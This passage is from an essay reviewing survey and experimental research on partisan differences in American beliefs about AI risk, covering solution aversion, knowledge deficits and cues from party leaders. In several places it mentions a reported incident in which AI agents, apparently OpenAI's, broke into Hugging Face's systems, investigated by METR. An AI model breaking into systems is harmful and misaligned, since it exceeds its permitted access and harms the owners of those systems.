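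The experimental part of the survey avoids this problem. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, and those who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. Left and right made similar choices. This comparison did not hold perceived risk constant, so if people on the right saw much less risk, they should have shown a weaker preference for safety.

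The researchers had also expected people on the left to prefer government rules to self-regulation by technology firms more strongly than people on the right did, but they found only a modest difference. The 2,012 U.S. respondents overall preferred government authority to company authority, and their average support for regulating AI was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the ideological comparisons pool all seven countries, a left-right divide within the United States might not show up in them.

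Surveys rarely measure people's dislike of restrictions on technology, though it is closer to the supposed cause than party or ideology. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, measured a similar attitude in a large survey of American adults: whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. They found that this preference was related to concern about AI. Solution aversion could explain the relationship, if people who want unrestricted innovation play down the dangers. It could equally be that worrying about AI leads people to favour precaution.

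### Changing beliefs with a message

An experiment can show the direction of cause and effect because the researchers decide who receives what. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that changed what people believed about AI and then measured their support for regulation. The 2,142 American participants read a text about AI's environmental harms, a text about its environmental benefits, or nothing. According to the negative text, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. According to the positive text, AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050.

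Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive) and used a scale of the same length to say whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation.

| Outcome | Average with no text | Change after the negative text | Change after the positive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's expected effect on the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 |

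The texts changed beliefs a great deal and support for regulation only slightly. Neither text changed support by a statistically significant amount on a conventional two-sided test, compared with the group that read nothing, although the negative text came close (p = 0.053). People who read the positive text differed clearly from those who read the negative one, rating AI's environmental effect about 50 points higher and supporting regulation about 10 points less.

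This is good evidence that belief in AI risk has at least a small effect on support for regulation. It also fits the national polls, in which beliefs about AI's overall impact could explain only a small part of the partisan gap on policy. If the effect really is that small, much of the survey correlation between seeing risk and wanting rules must have another cause, and dislike of rules is one candidate. But a short text may change people's answers without changing their deeper convictions, which may have more effect on their policy views.

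Brodeur and colleagues did not set out to test whether dislike of regulation lowers belief in a risk. The negative text named no remedy, so it gave readers no new reason to resist the facts, and the paper does not report results by party. The environment is also an unusual subject, because the parties disagreed about it long before AI. A Republican who doubts that data centres damage the climate might readily believe that an AI agent broke into a computer.

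### Warnings, an incident and "more regulation"

Messages about catastrophe tend to do worse than messages about everyday harms, and dislike of regulation is not needed to explain this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people to find messages that would mobilise the public to demand safeguards. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

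Solution aversion should mainly affect people who dislike the rules, so it would not predict that messages fail everywhere. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest instead that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test these explanations against one another, and a message can fail to mobilise people even if they believe it. But their last explanation predicts that a real incident should persuade people who have dismissed warnings about the future.

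*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports roughly this pattern. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

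In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and both conservatives and liberals found catastrophic risks more plausible afterward. The executives' warnings were forecasts, while the break-in had already happened. If conservatives had rejected the July warnings mainly to avoid regulation, they should have shown similar resistance to the account of the break-in, since it supports the same rules at least as well.

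Engagious describes conservatives as "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". These measures included government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a kill switch and tighter export controls on AI chips. Some liberals also had doubts, expecting companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

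In July, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so support did not require belief in the risk. In August, conservatives came to take the risk more seriously while remaining suspicious of regulation, so their suspicion did not prevent belief. This is some of the most direct evidence against strong solution aversion about AI, but its quality is low.

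Focus groups can show how people talk about a subject and which arguments they raise, but they are a poor way to measure how common an opinion is or what caused it to change. Participants hear one another, so one person's horror can spread to the others. Engagious reports no percentages and did not randomly assign participants to the July or August script. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could three more weeks of news about AI.

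The order of the script also matters. Participants heard about present harms, then the break-in, then future dangers, and finally what the government should do. They had already reacted to the incident before the rules came up, so solution aversion could have affected that reaction only in people who guessed that the script would propose regulation. In ordinary political debate, people often hear about the incident and the proposed law together.

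### The missing experiment

A better test would give Democrats and Republicans the same account of the break-in, taken from METR's investigation, and vary only the proposal that follows. Half of the participants from each party, chosen at random, would read about a proposed federal law requiring AI developers to keep a working kill switch. The other half would read about a voluntary industry standard with the same technical requirement. The two proposals would differ only in whether the government enforced them. Comparing a kill switch law with, for example, a prize for safety research would not isolate dislike of regulation, because those remedies also differ in cost and purpose.

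As in the climate experiments, participants should not be able to infer from the proposal who wrote the account. They should know that the proposal's backers had no part in the investigation and that a computer chose the proposal at random. Researchers should measure individualism before mentioning AI, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did, because party only roughly predicts who dislikes regulation.

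After reading, participants would first say whether they think the account is accurate, then whether they support the proposal. Suppose 55% of Republicans accept the account when it comes with the voluntary standard and 45% when it comes with the federal law, while 55% of Democrats accept it in both cases. The federal law would have lowered belief by 10 points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats, a 10-point difference between the parties' responses.

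Detecting such a difference takes a large sample because it depends on four percentages, each with its own sampling error. The number of people needed in each of the four cells (two parties times two proposals) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] ÷ d²

where p is the share in a cell who accept the account and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.2475 in every cell, so n is about 7.85 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or roughly 775. The whole experiment needs about 3,100 people.

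The table keeps the starting point at 55% and varies how far belief falls among Republicans.

| Fall in belief among Republicans only | People per cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 33 points, as in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment | about 65 | about 265 |
| 20 points | about 190 | about 760 |
| 10 points | about 775 | about 3,100 |
| 5 points | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, or about 10 points on a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes to. Testing whether an effect of that size differs between parties requires twice as many groups and twice as many people in each. Their experiment had about 430 people per group. If half of each group had been Democrats and half Republicans, a comparison of two groups could have reliably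 detected a difference between the parties' responses only if it was at least 19 points.

A third version of the account, with no proposal, would be worth adding even though it would bring the total to about 4,650 participants. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment had no such version. It would also be useful to add a group that reads only that the incident shows the need for "more regulation", since the conservatives in the focus groups reacted differently to that phrase than to specific measures.

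Careless readers could make a real effect harder to detect. In the American part of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 43.5% of respondents failed a question that tested whether they were reading the instructions. That test was demanding, but if 40% of participants in the new experiment don't notice which proposal they have read, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 6 points, and the total sample would have to grow from 3,100 to about 8,600. Researchers could avoid most of that increase by testing attention at the start and inviting only careful readers to continue. Removing careless readers after the experiment would be riskier, because the proposal itself might affect who stops paying attention.

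If 95% of both parties accept that the break-in happened, the question about accuracy will show almost no partisan gap, even if Republicans think the break-in matters less than Democrats do. Participants should therefore also say whether the account exaggerates the danger and how likely a similar incident is. Researchers should report the answers about future incidents separately, because they are forecasts.

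The experiment would be informative even if the parties responded alike. With 775 people per cell, the margin of error on the difference between their responses would be about 7 points either way, so finding no difference would make a true difference of more than about 7 points unlikely. That result would not show whether years of hearing AI risk and federal rules mentioned together have a stronger influence than one short text. At the 75 cents per participant that Brodeur and colleagues paid, 3,100 people would cost only about $2,300 before the survey platform's fees.

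## Education and technical knowledge

The knowledge-deficit explanation holds that people reject scientific findings because they know too little science to follow the evidence. It does not assume they have a motive for rejecting them. On this view, better teaching should make people more accepting. If Republicans doubted AI risk findings because they knew too little science, the Republicans who know most should doubt them least, and the partisan gap should be smallest among the best-informed members of each party.

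Researchers measure several kinds of knowledge, which are poor substitutes for one another. Schooling is the level of education a person has completed. Science literacy is knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods, which researchers usually test with a short quiz. Knowledge of AI is narrower and includes knowing that a chatbot can make things up. Using AI is different from knowing about it, since someone can draft emails with a chatbot every day without having heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

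### More knowledge, more disagreement about climate change

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the explanation on 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, took an eight-question science quiz and answered 14 questions on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one numeracy question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat cost $1.00 more than the ball. Only 12% correctly answered that the ball cost 5 cents.

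People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance caused people to underestimate climate change, those with higher scores should have been more concerned. Higher scores also didn't go with more agreement between the two cultural groups that Kahan later studied in the geoengineering experiment. Higher combined scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The hierarchical individualists scored higher on both tests, averaging 6.3 out of 8 on the science quiz and 8.0 out of 14 on numeracy, compared with 6.0 and 7.5 for the egalitarian communitarians.

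The gap widened slightly as scores rose. Kahan and colleagues' regression implies that typical members of the two groups were about 4.7 points apart on the risk scale if they scored one standard deviation below average, and about 5.6 points apart if they scored one standard deviation above. Most of the disagreement was therefore already present among low scorers, and knowledge was not the main reason for it.

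The study is only indirect evidence about partisans because it grouped people by cultural outlook rather than party. The average hierarchical individualist in the sample was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic.

The same survey also asked about nuclear power. In this case, better-informed people in both groups were less worried. The groups were still further apart at higher scores, because the difference between better- and less-informed people was larger among hierarchical individualists.

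Kahan and colleagues offer a social explanation. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expresses worry about climate change may lose coworkers' goodwill, while one person's opinion makes no difference to the climate. Most people therefore gain more from agreeing with their friends than from being right. People who know more science and reason better are also better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest. The researchers called this their best provisional understanding and wanted experiments to test it.

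### Topics that education does and does not divide

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics, using General Social Survey data from 2006 and 2010. They used three measures: general education, whether people had taken science courses in both high school and college, and scores on a science quiz. The table shows, for each measure, where the gap between liberals and conservatives was significantly wider among people who ranked higher on it.

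| Topic | Respondents | Wider with general education | Wider with science courses | Wider with science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | No | No | No |

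The climate result adds little to the 2012 study because it comes from only 141 people, and the survey asked how concerned they were assuming climate change is happening. The last two rows are more useful for thinking about AI. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a new technology with possible dangers, and liberals and conservatives hardly disagreed about it at the time. Education did not create a division on nanotechnology, and was associated with a wider gap only on topics where liberals and conservatives already disagreed.

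Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. Educated people may also be overconfident, if education raises their confidence in their opinions faster than it raises their knowledge. Neither explanation requires people to distort the evidence skilfully. The researchers also leave open whether education causes the divide to widen.

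In a 2013 survey of 2,000 people, the Cultural Cognition Project found that higher science literacy was associated with more division over climate change, fracking and the legalisation of marijuana. Kahan's group considers this pattern fairly common among risks that already divide the public along cultural lines, but says that few risks do. On other risks, it expects the most science-literate people on every side to converge on the best evidence, mainly because they are better at recognising who knows what they are talking about.

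Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tested something close to that expectation in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific topics that a separate group had rated as politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on most of them. The researchers combined tests of reflective thinking, openness to contrary evidence and resistance to impressive-sounding nonsense into one measure of "cognitive sophistication", then correlated it with acceptance of the science for each topic, party and sample. Of the 68 correlations, 40 were positive, 22 were too weak to distinguish from zero and 6 were negative.

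The knowledge-deficit explanation fits attitudes toward vaccines well. More sophisticated people in both parties were more accepting of vaccine safety, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.46 among Democrats in the two samples and 0.31 and 0.48 among Republicans. The explanation does not fit attitudes toward global warming, where the correlations were 0.30 and 0.40 among Democrats but −0.04 and −0.16 among Republicans.

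Pennycook and colleagues count a topic as support for Kahan's theory only if the parties move in opposite directions as sophistication rises. Global warming, evolution and the Big Bang meet that standard in the second sample, and no topic does in the first. The researchers have some reason to give less weight to the second sample's results, because nearly half of its participants had failed at least one attention check. But testing the knowledge-deficit explanation doesn't require so strict a standard. That explanation predicts that the parties converge as sophistication rises, and on warming they were further apart among sophisticated people in both samples, whether Republican acceptance fell or stayed level.

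### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

Kahan and others also ran an experiment that seemed to show numerate people using their skill to protect their political views. Participants had to interpret the results of a fictional study. Suppose that crime fell in 75 of the 100 cities that passed a gun law and in 25 of the 30 cities that did not. The law is associated with a worse result, because crime fell in 75% of the cities with it and 83% of those without it. A hasty reader who compares only 75 with 25 would conclude that the law worked.

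Numerate people were more likely than others to interpret a table of study results correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the table was about gun control, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed most about what this kind of table showed.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication that succeeded, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. Kahan and his coauthor Ellen Peters had replied that the failures might be due to small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original sample. They used five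 topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

Participants showed political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved answers by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them. On gun control, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and about 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original finding, although the difference could be due to chance because only about a fifth of the sample saw that topic.

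*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* describes an experiment in which participants judged fictional studies in line with their existing attitudes. Numeracy had no significant effect on the strength of this bias, but the researchers considered this result inconclusive.

These failures weaken Kahan's explanation for why better-informed Americans disagree more about climate change. They do disagree more, but it is much less clear that this is because their skill makes them more biased.

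Educated partisans could also disagree more because they have read more. Imagine a Democrat and a Republican who each start out 50% sure of a claim. The Democrat reads three articles supporting it and the Republican reads three disputing it. Each reader trusts the articles enough that every one doubles the odds they give to the position it takes. Under Bayes' rule, the Democrat ends up 89% sure and the Republican 11%, a gap of 78 points, although neither reasoned badly about what they read. Two people who read nothing would both still be 50% sure.

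Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Bayesian or biased?* that most experiments on politically motivated reasoning cannot separate it from the effect of prior beliefs. Information that offends a participant's politics usually also contradicts what they already believed about the facts, and people judge such information more harshly even when politics is not involved.

Tappin and colleagues measured people's beliefs before giving them new evidence. They asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true, then showed them the word "true" or "false" after each one. Participants knew this signal was right two-thirds of the time. Someone who gave a statement a 60% chance should therefore move to 75% after seeing "true" and to 43% after seeing "false", whichever party the statement helps. The researchers found little evidence that people who did well on a test of analytic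 thinking were more biased towards their party. In this experiment and a second one, those people tended to end up closer to the correct figure.

The design has a weakness as a test of Kahan's theory, because a single word gives a clever partisan nothing to dispute, whereas a long report on AI agents would give them plenty. An advantage is that it measures what people believe afterwards instead of how they rate the information. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of research linking coffee to a disease, yet still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Republicans might likewise call METR's investigation flawed and still conclude that AI agents are more dangerous than they had thought.

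### Schooling and belief in AI risk

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults. Respondents chose one of five answers about how risky AI will be for society, and the report combines the top two as "very/extremely risky".

| Group | Very or extremely risky for society | Very or extremely beneficial for society |
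|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48.3% | 20.8% |
| Some college | 49.2% | 26.2% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| Democrats | 48.7% | 27.1% |
| Republicans | 47.0% | 29.0% |

Education and party made almost no difference to perceived risk, but education made more difference to other opinions. Graduates were somewhat more likely to expect large benefits, and 61% of them supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39% of people with no more than a high school education. Palm and colleagues similarly found that more educated Americans were more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, while being a Republican or a Democrat was unrelated to any of the attitudes they measured. More educated people seem to expect more benefit from AI but not much less risk.

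These figures provide little support for the knowledge-deficit explanation, but they do not rule out an interaction, in which education has different effects in the two parties. In the following invented example, each party has equal numbers of people at each level of education.

| Share calling AI very risky (invented figures) | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more | All levels |
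|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 49% | 57% | 48.7% |
| Republicans | 56% | 49% | 39% | 48.0% |
| Both parties | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48.3% |

In this hypothetical table, education raises concern by 17 points among Democrats and lowers it by 17 among Republicans, even though the averages in the last row and last column are close to the real ones. Eom and colleagues report answers by education and by party, but not by education within each party, so their published figures cannot rule out this pattern.

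The similar party averages do make the climate pattern unlikely. In Kahan's climate study, one side was more worried at every level of knowledge, and the gap widened as knowledge increased. In the invented example, the averages are close only because Republicans with little schooling are 16 points *more* worried than comparable Democrats. If Democrats were instead at least as worried as Republicans at every level of education, and a third of each party were graduates, an overall gap of 1.7 points would allow a gap of at most about 5 points among graduates. Sampling error could add several points, but not enough to approach the division over climate change.

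The survey is also a year older than the ABC poll that found a 16-point partisan gap on extinction. The combined category could hide a difference in intensity if more Democrats chose the highest answer and more Republicans chose the one below it.

### Knowledge of AI

Education level is a weak indicator of whether someone understands AI. Many people finished their education decades before ChatGPT, and a degree in history or nursing may not have covered machine learning. A better test of the knowledge-deficit explanation would be to quiz people about AI and compare the partisan gap among high scorers with the gap among low scorers.

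No published American study appears to have done this for AI risk. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, notes that few researchers have studied political orientation and AI, and that the evidence on technical knowledge is mixed. In some studies, people with more computer literacy see algorithms as fairer. In others, they see more risk because they know more about how companies use personal data. Attitudes may therefore depend more on what people know about AI than on how much they know.

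The closest available study, Wen and Chen's *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, surveyed 502 people in Taiwan about the benefits of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Knowledge and science news influenced their views more than political ideology did. However, the study concerns benefits rather than dangers, and Taiwan's political divisions differ from America's. Wen and Chen also expect ideology to matter more as people use AI more widely.

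Eom and colleagues may already have the data for an American test. Besides party and perceived risk, their survey asked what people know about AI's tendency to make things up. About 68% rejected the claim that AI connected to the internet will never do so, while 18% agreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. The researchers could compare the link between knowledge and perceived risk among Democrats with the link among Republicans. To detect a difference as large as the one between Kahan's two cultural groups, where the correlations were 0.2 apart, they would need roughly

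n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 390 people in each party

for an 80% chance of success. A survey of 2,519 people almost certainly includes that many.

Questions about AI's mistakes would bias such a test, though, because people who score well on them know about AI's failings and might see more risk for that reason alone. A fairer test would also include questions about how AI systems are trained and what they do well.

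It would also help to measure whether people have heard of the finding, since not having heard of it is the simplest kind of knowledge deficit. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups, for example, had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. This ignorance may keep concern low across the whole population, but it creates a partisan gap only if one party has heard less about the incident than the other.

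The knowledge-deficit explanation also applies only to questions on which informed people agree, such as whether the break-in happened. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so any disagreement about it between well-informed Republicans and Democrats may be no different.

### Using AI at work

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, so they might have more experience of its faults. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analysed 34,749 responses from workers aged 25 to 65 in Gallup's workforce surveys from 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least a few times a week.

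Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be frequent users. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same education, the gap fell to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. It shrank because 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than people who had not gone beyond high school. That difference in degrees accounts for 0.27 × 16.2 = 4.4 points of the gap. A slightly larger share of Republicans had some college but no degree, which offsets 0.4 points and leaves the 4 points that disappeared. When the researchers also compared people in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

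Schooling cannot explain a partisan gap on AI risk. In the Wisconsin survey, the shares of college graduates and people with a high school education who called AI very risky differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Even with far more graduates among Democrats, that difference would produce a partisan gap of about 0.1 points.

Researchers have rarely looked at experience of using AI and party together, so the role of experience is harder to dismiss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center breaks down the answers to its summer 2026 survey separately by party and by how much people use AI, as the Wisconsin researchers did. Among workers who used AI, Democrats more often used it to generate ideas and pull information together, while Republicans more often used it to deal with customers and make predictions. People who use AI the same amount may therefore learn different things about what can go wrong.

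Democrats and Republicans have begun to differ on whether their jobs are at risk. Through 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could be due to chance. In a revised version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis report that by the first quarter of 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 points. They say it is the only difference between the parties that schooling and occupation do not explain. Democrats are probably more worried, since they were more likely than Republicans to tell Annenberg that they feared losing work to AI.

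One quarter's figures could be a fluke, and expecting to lose a job to AI is a forecast about the economy rather than a finding about dangerous systems. But the gap in AI use barely changed over the same months, from 5.3 points to 5.1, so a sudden difference in experience with AI is an unlikely cause. Education and occupation are also unlikely causes because they change slowly, whereas news coverage and politicians' statements can change within weeks.

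## Cues from party leaders

A person can adopt a party leader's view of AI risk without having any opinion about regulation. For example, a Republican who has never thought about federal AI rules might hear Donald Trump call fears of AI a hoax. Having trusted Trump on other subjects and with no time to study AI, this person might tell a pollster that the danger is exaggerated. A Democrat could start worrying about AI in the same way after hearing Barack Obama, who urged the party in September 2026 to campaign on the issue, according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

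People who follow a party leader's cue on AI risk are not necessarily reasoning badly. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks Trump would call AI risk a hoax only if it were one should become more doubtful of the risk after hearing him say so. That trust may be misplaced, but readers who believe METR's account of the break-in also rely on trust. Following a leader becomes motivated reasoning when people agree out of loyalty, whether or not they think the leader knows anything about AI.

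People who follow Republican leaders' positions are hard to tell apart from people who dislike regulation themselves, because those leaders usually dislike it too. To separate the two groups, researchers need a leader who sometimes supports what the party normally opposes.

### When Trump took both sides

Trump has made both liberal and conservative statements about policy, sometimes about the same policy. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope used this record in an experiment. They told some participants that Trump held a liberal position on a policy, told others that he held a conservative one, and told the rest nothing about Trump. Everyone then gave their own opinion.

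Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to adopt Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Dislike of government cannot explain why conservatives moved in a liberal direction. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does. They also found weaker evidence of a similar effect among Democrats who heard Obama's positions.

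Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues. A few weeks before the 2018 elections, participants rated how much they cared about each issue. After the elections, they said whether they supported a policy on each issue, with the question randomly assigned to mention a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one or neither. Barber and Pope scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table gives the results for Republicans, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

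| How much the person cared about the issue | Change after a liberal Trump position | Change after a conservative Trump position |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) |
| Very much | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

A change of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. Caring about an issue made Republicans about 30% less responsive when Trump departed from the party's usual position, but they still responded. When Trump took the party's usual position, those who cared most moved furthest. The intervals overlap, and the top row is less certain than the bottom one because participants rated only 3% of issues as ones they did not care about at all.

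The message that AI risk is a hoax, so no new rules are needed, is close to the usual Republican position on regulating business. Based on the table, Republicans who care a lot about AI might be more receptive to this message than those who don't. If Trump endorsed strict AI rules instead, many Republicans would probably come to support them, since even those who cared very much moved 0.22 in the liberal direction.

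But these experiments measured opinions about policy, and people can follow a leader on policy without changing their factual beliefs. A Republican might drop support for AI testing because Trump opposes it and still believe that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Barber and Pope also say they cannot tell whether participants were following Trump personally or the Republican party, since people know he leads it.

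The finding that less knowledgeable people followed Trump most seems to conflict with the climate surveys, in which better-informed partisans disagree more. This may be because the experimenters gave the cue to everyone in the relevant groups, while in ordinary life people who follow politics hear it more often. Those people may also have known Trump's position before the experiment, in which case hearing it again would change little.

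### Party leaders and the climate gap

Republicans and Democrats once held similar views on global warming. During the 1988 campaign George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans.

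The parties' leaders grew further apart on climate policy over the same years. Al Gore, the Democratic vice president until 2001, became the best-known campaigner for cutting emissions, and George W. Bush, the next president, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that would have required cuts. Some Republicans may have followed Bush, and others may have reacted against Gore.

The proposed remedies also became more concrete, which is when solution aversion should begin to matter. A treaty with binding limits threatens someone who dislikes regulation more immediately than a speech about the greenhouse effect does. The history therefore fits both explanations. The gap was already wide in 2008, when the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, was campaigning for cap-and-trade, so the history doesn't suggest that one leader can easily reverse the division.

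### State legislators before the parties chose sides

Legislators took up AI before either party had a settled position on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined the debates over four sets of AI rules that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

The legislators surveyed agreed on general principles. Of these legislators, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% supported "careful management". The parties differed more on questions about specific types of rules or uses of AI.

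| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labour | 30% | 18% | 12 |
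| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

The first two rows resemble the national polls, with a small gap on risk and a larger one on policy. But only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on most of these gaps is 15 to 18 points. The parties very probably did differ over formal regulation, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference in general concern.

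The partisan gaps are widest on police and military uses. Those questions were about risk and proposed no rules, so dislike of regulation is unlikely to explain why Republicans see little danger in autonomous weapons. Legislators more likely applied what their parties already thought about the police and the armed forces.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. The policy tool matters most for solution aversion, because it is what people who dislike regulation would object to.

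In Illinois, the parties did divide over a stricter rule. In 2019, members of both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess interview videos. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, and some opponents called the reporting a burden on small businesses. But the amendment also brought race into the debate, so its strictness may not have been what divided the parties.

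Two Colorado laws suggest that a bill's strictness matters less to how legislators vote than it first appears. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their own algorithms for discrimination and report the results. The law had no enforcement provisions but still passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 a much stricter law stopped police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems until the state had worked out rules. Some Republicans voted for it, including outspoken opponents of the insurance law.

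Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. Six academics testified for the 2022 bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed it. The 2022 law also restricted public bodies rather than private businesses, and people who distrust government may welcome limits on what the police can buy. This fits a dislike of rules for business better than a dislike of rules in general.

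In Idaho's 2019 debate, criminal defence lawyers unexpectedly showed something close to solution aversion. Republicans had sponsored a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, and an early version required proof that such software was free from bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem". The lawyers wanted to replace cash bail, which they considered unfair to the poor, and restrictions on the software would have made that harder. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. The legislature passed it unanimously after the sponsor dropped the bias requirement but kept a rule that the tools must be open to public inspection.

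The defence lawyers may sincerely have thought the evidence of bias was weak. But the most sceptical witness in the debate had a reason to dislike the remedy, and it was unrelated to the usual Republican case against regulation.

All four cases ended in laws, as Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge, so they provide little evidence about bills that failed because of party conflict. They also end in 2022, before Trump or any other national leader had made AI a regular subject of party politics.

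### Congress in 2026

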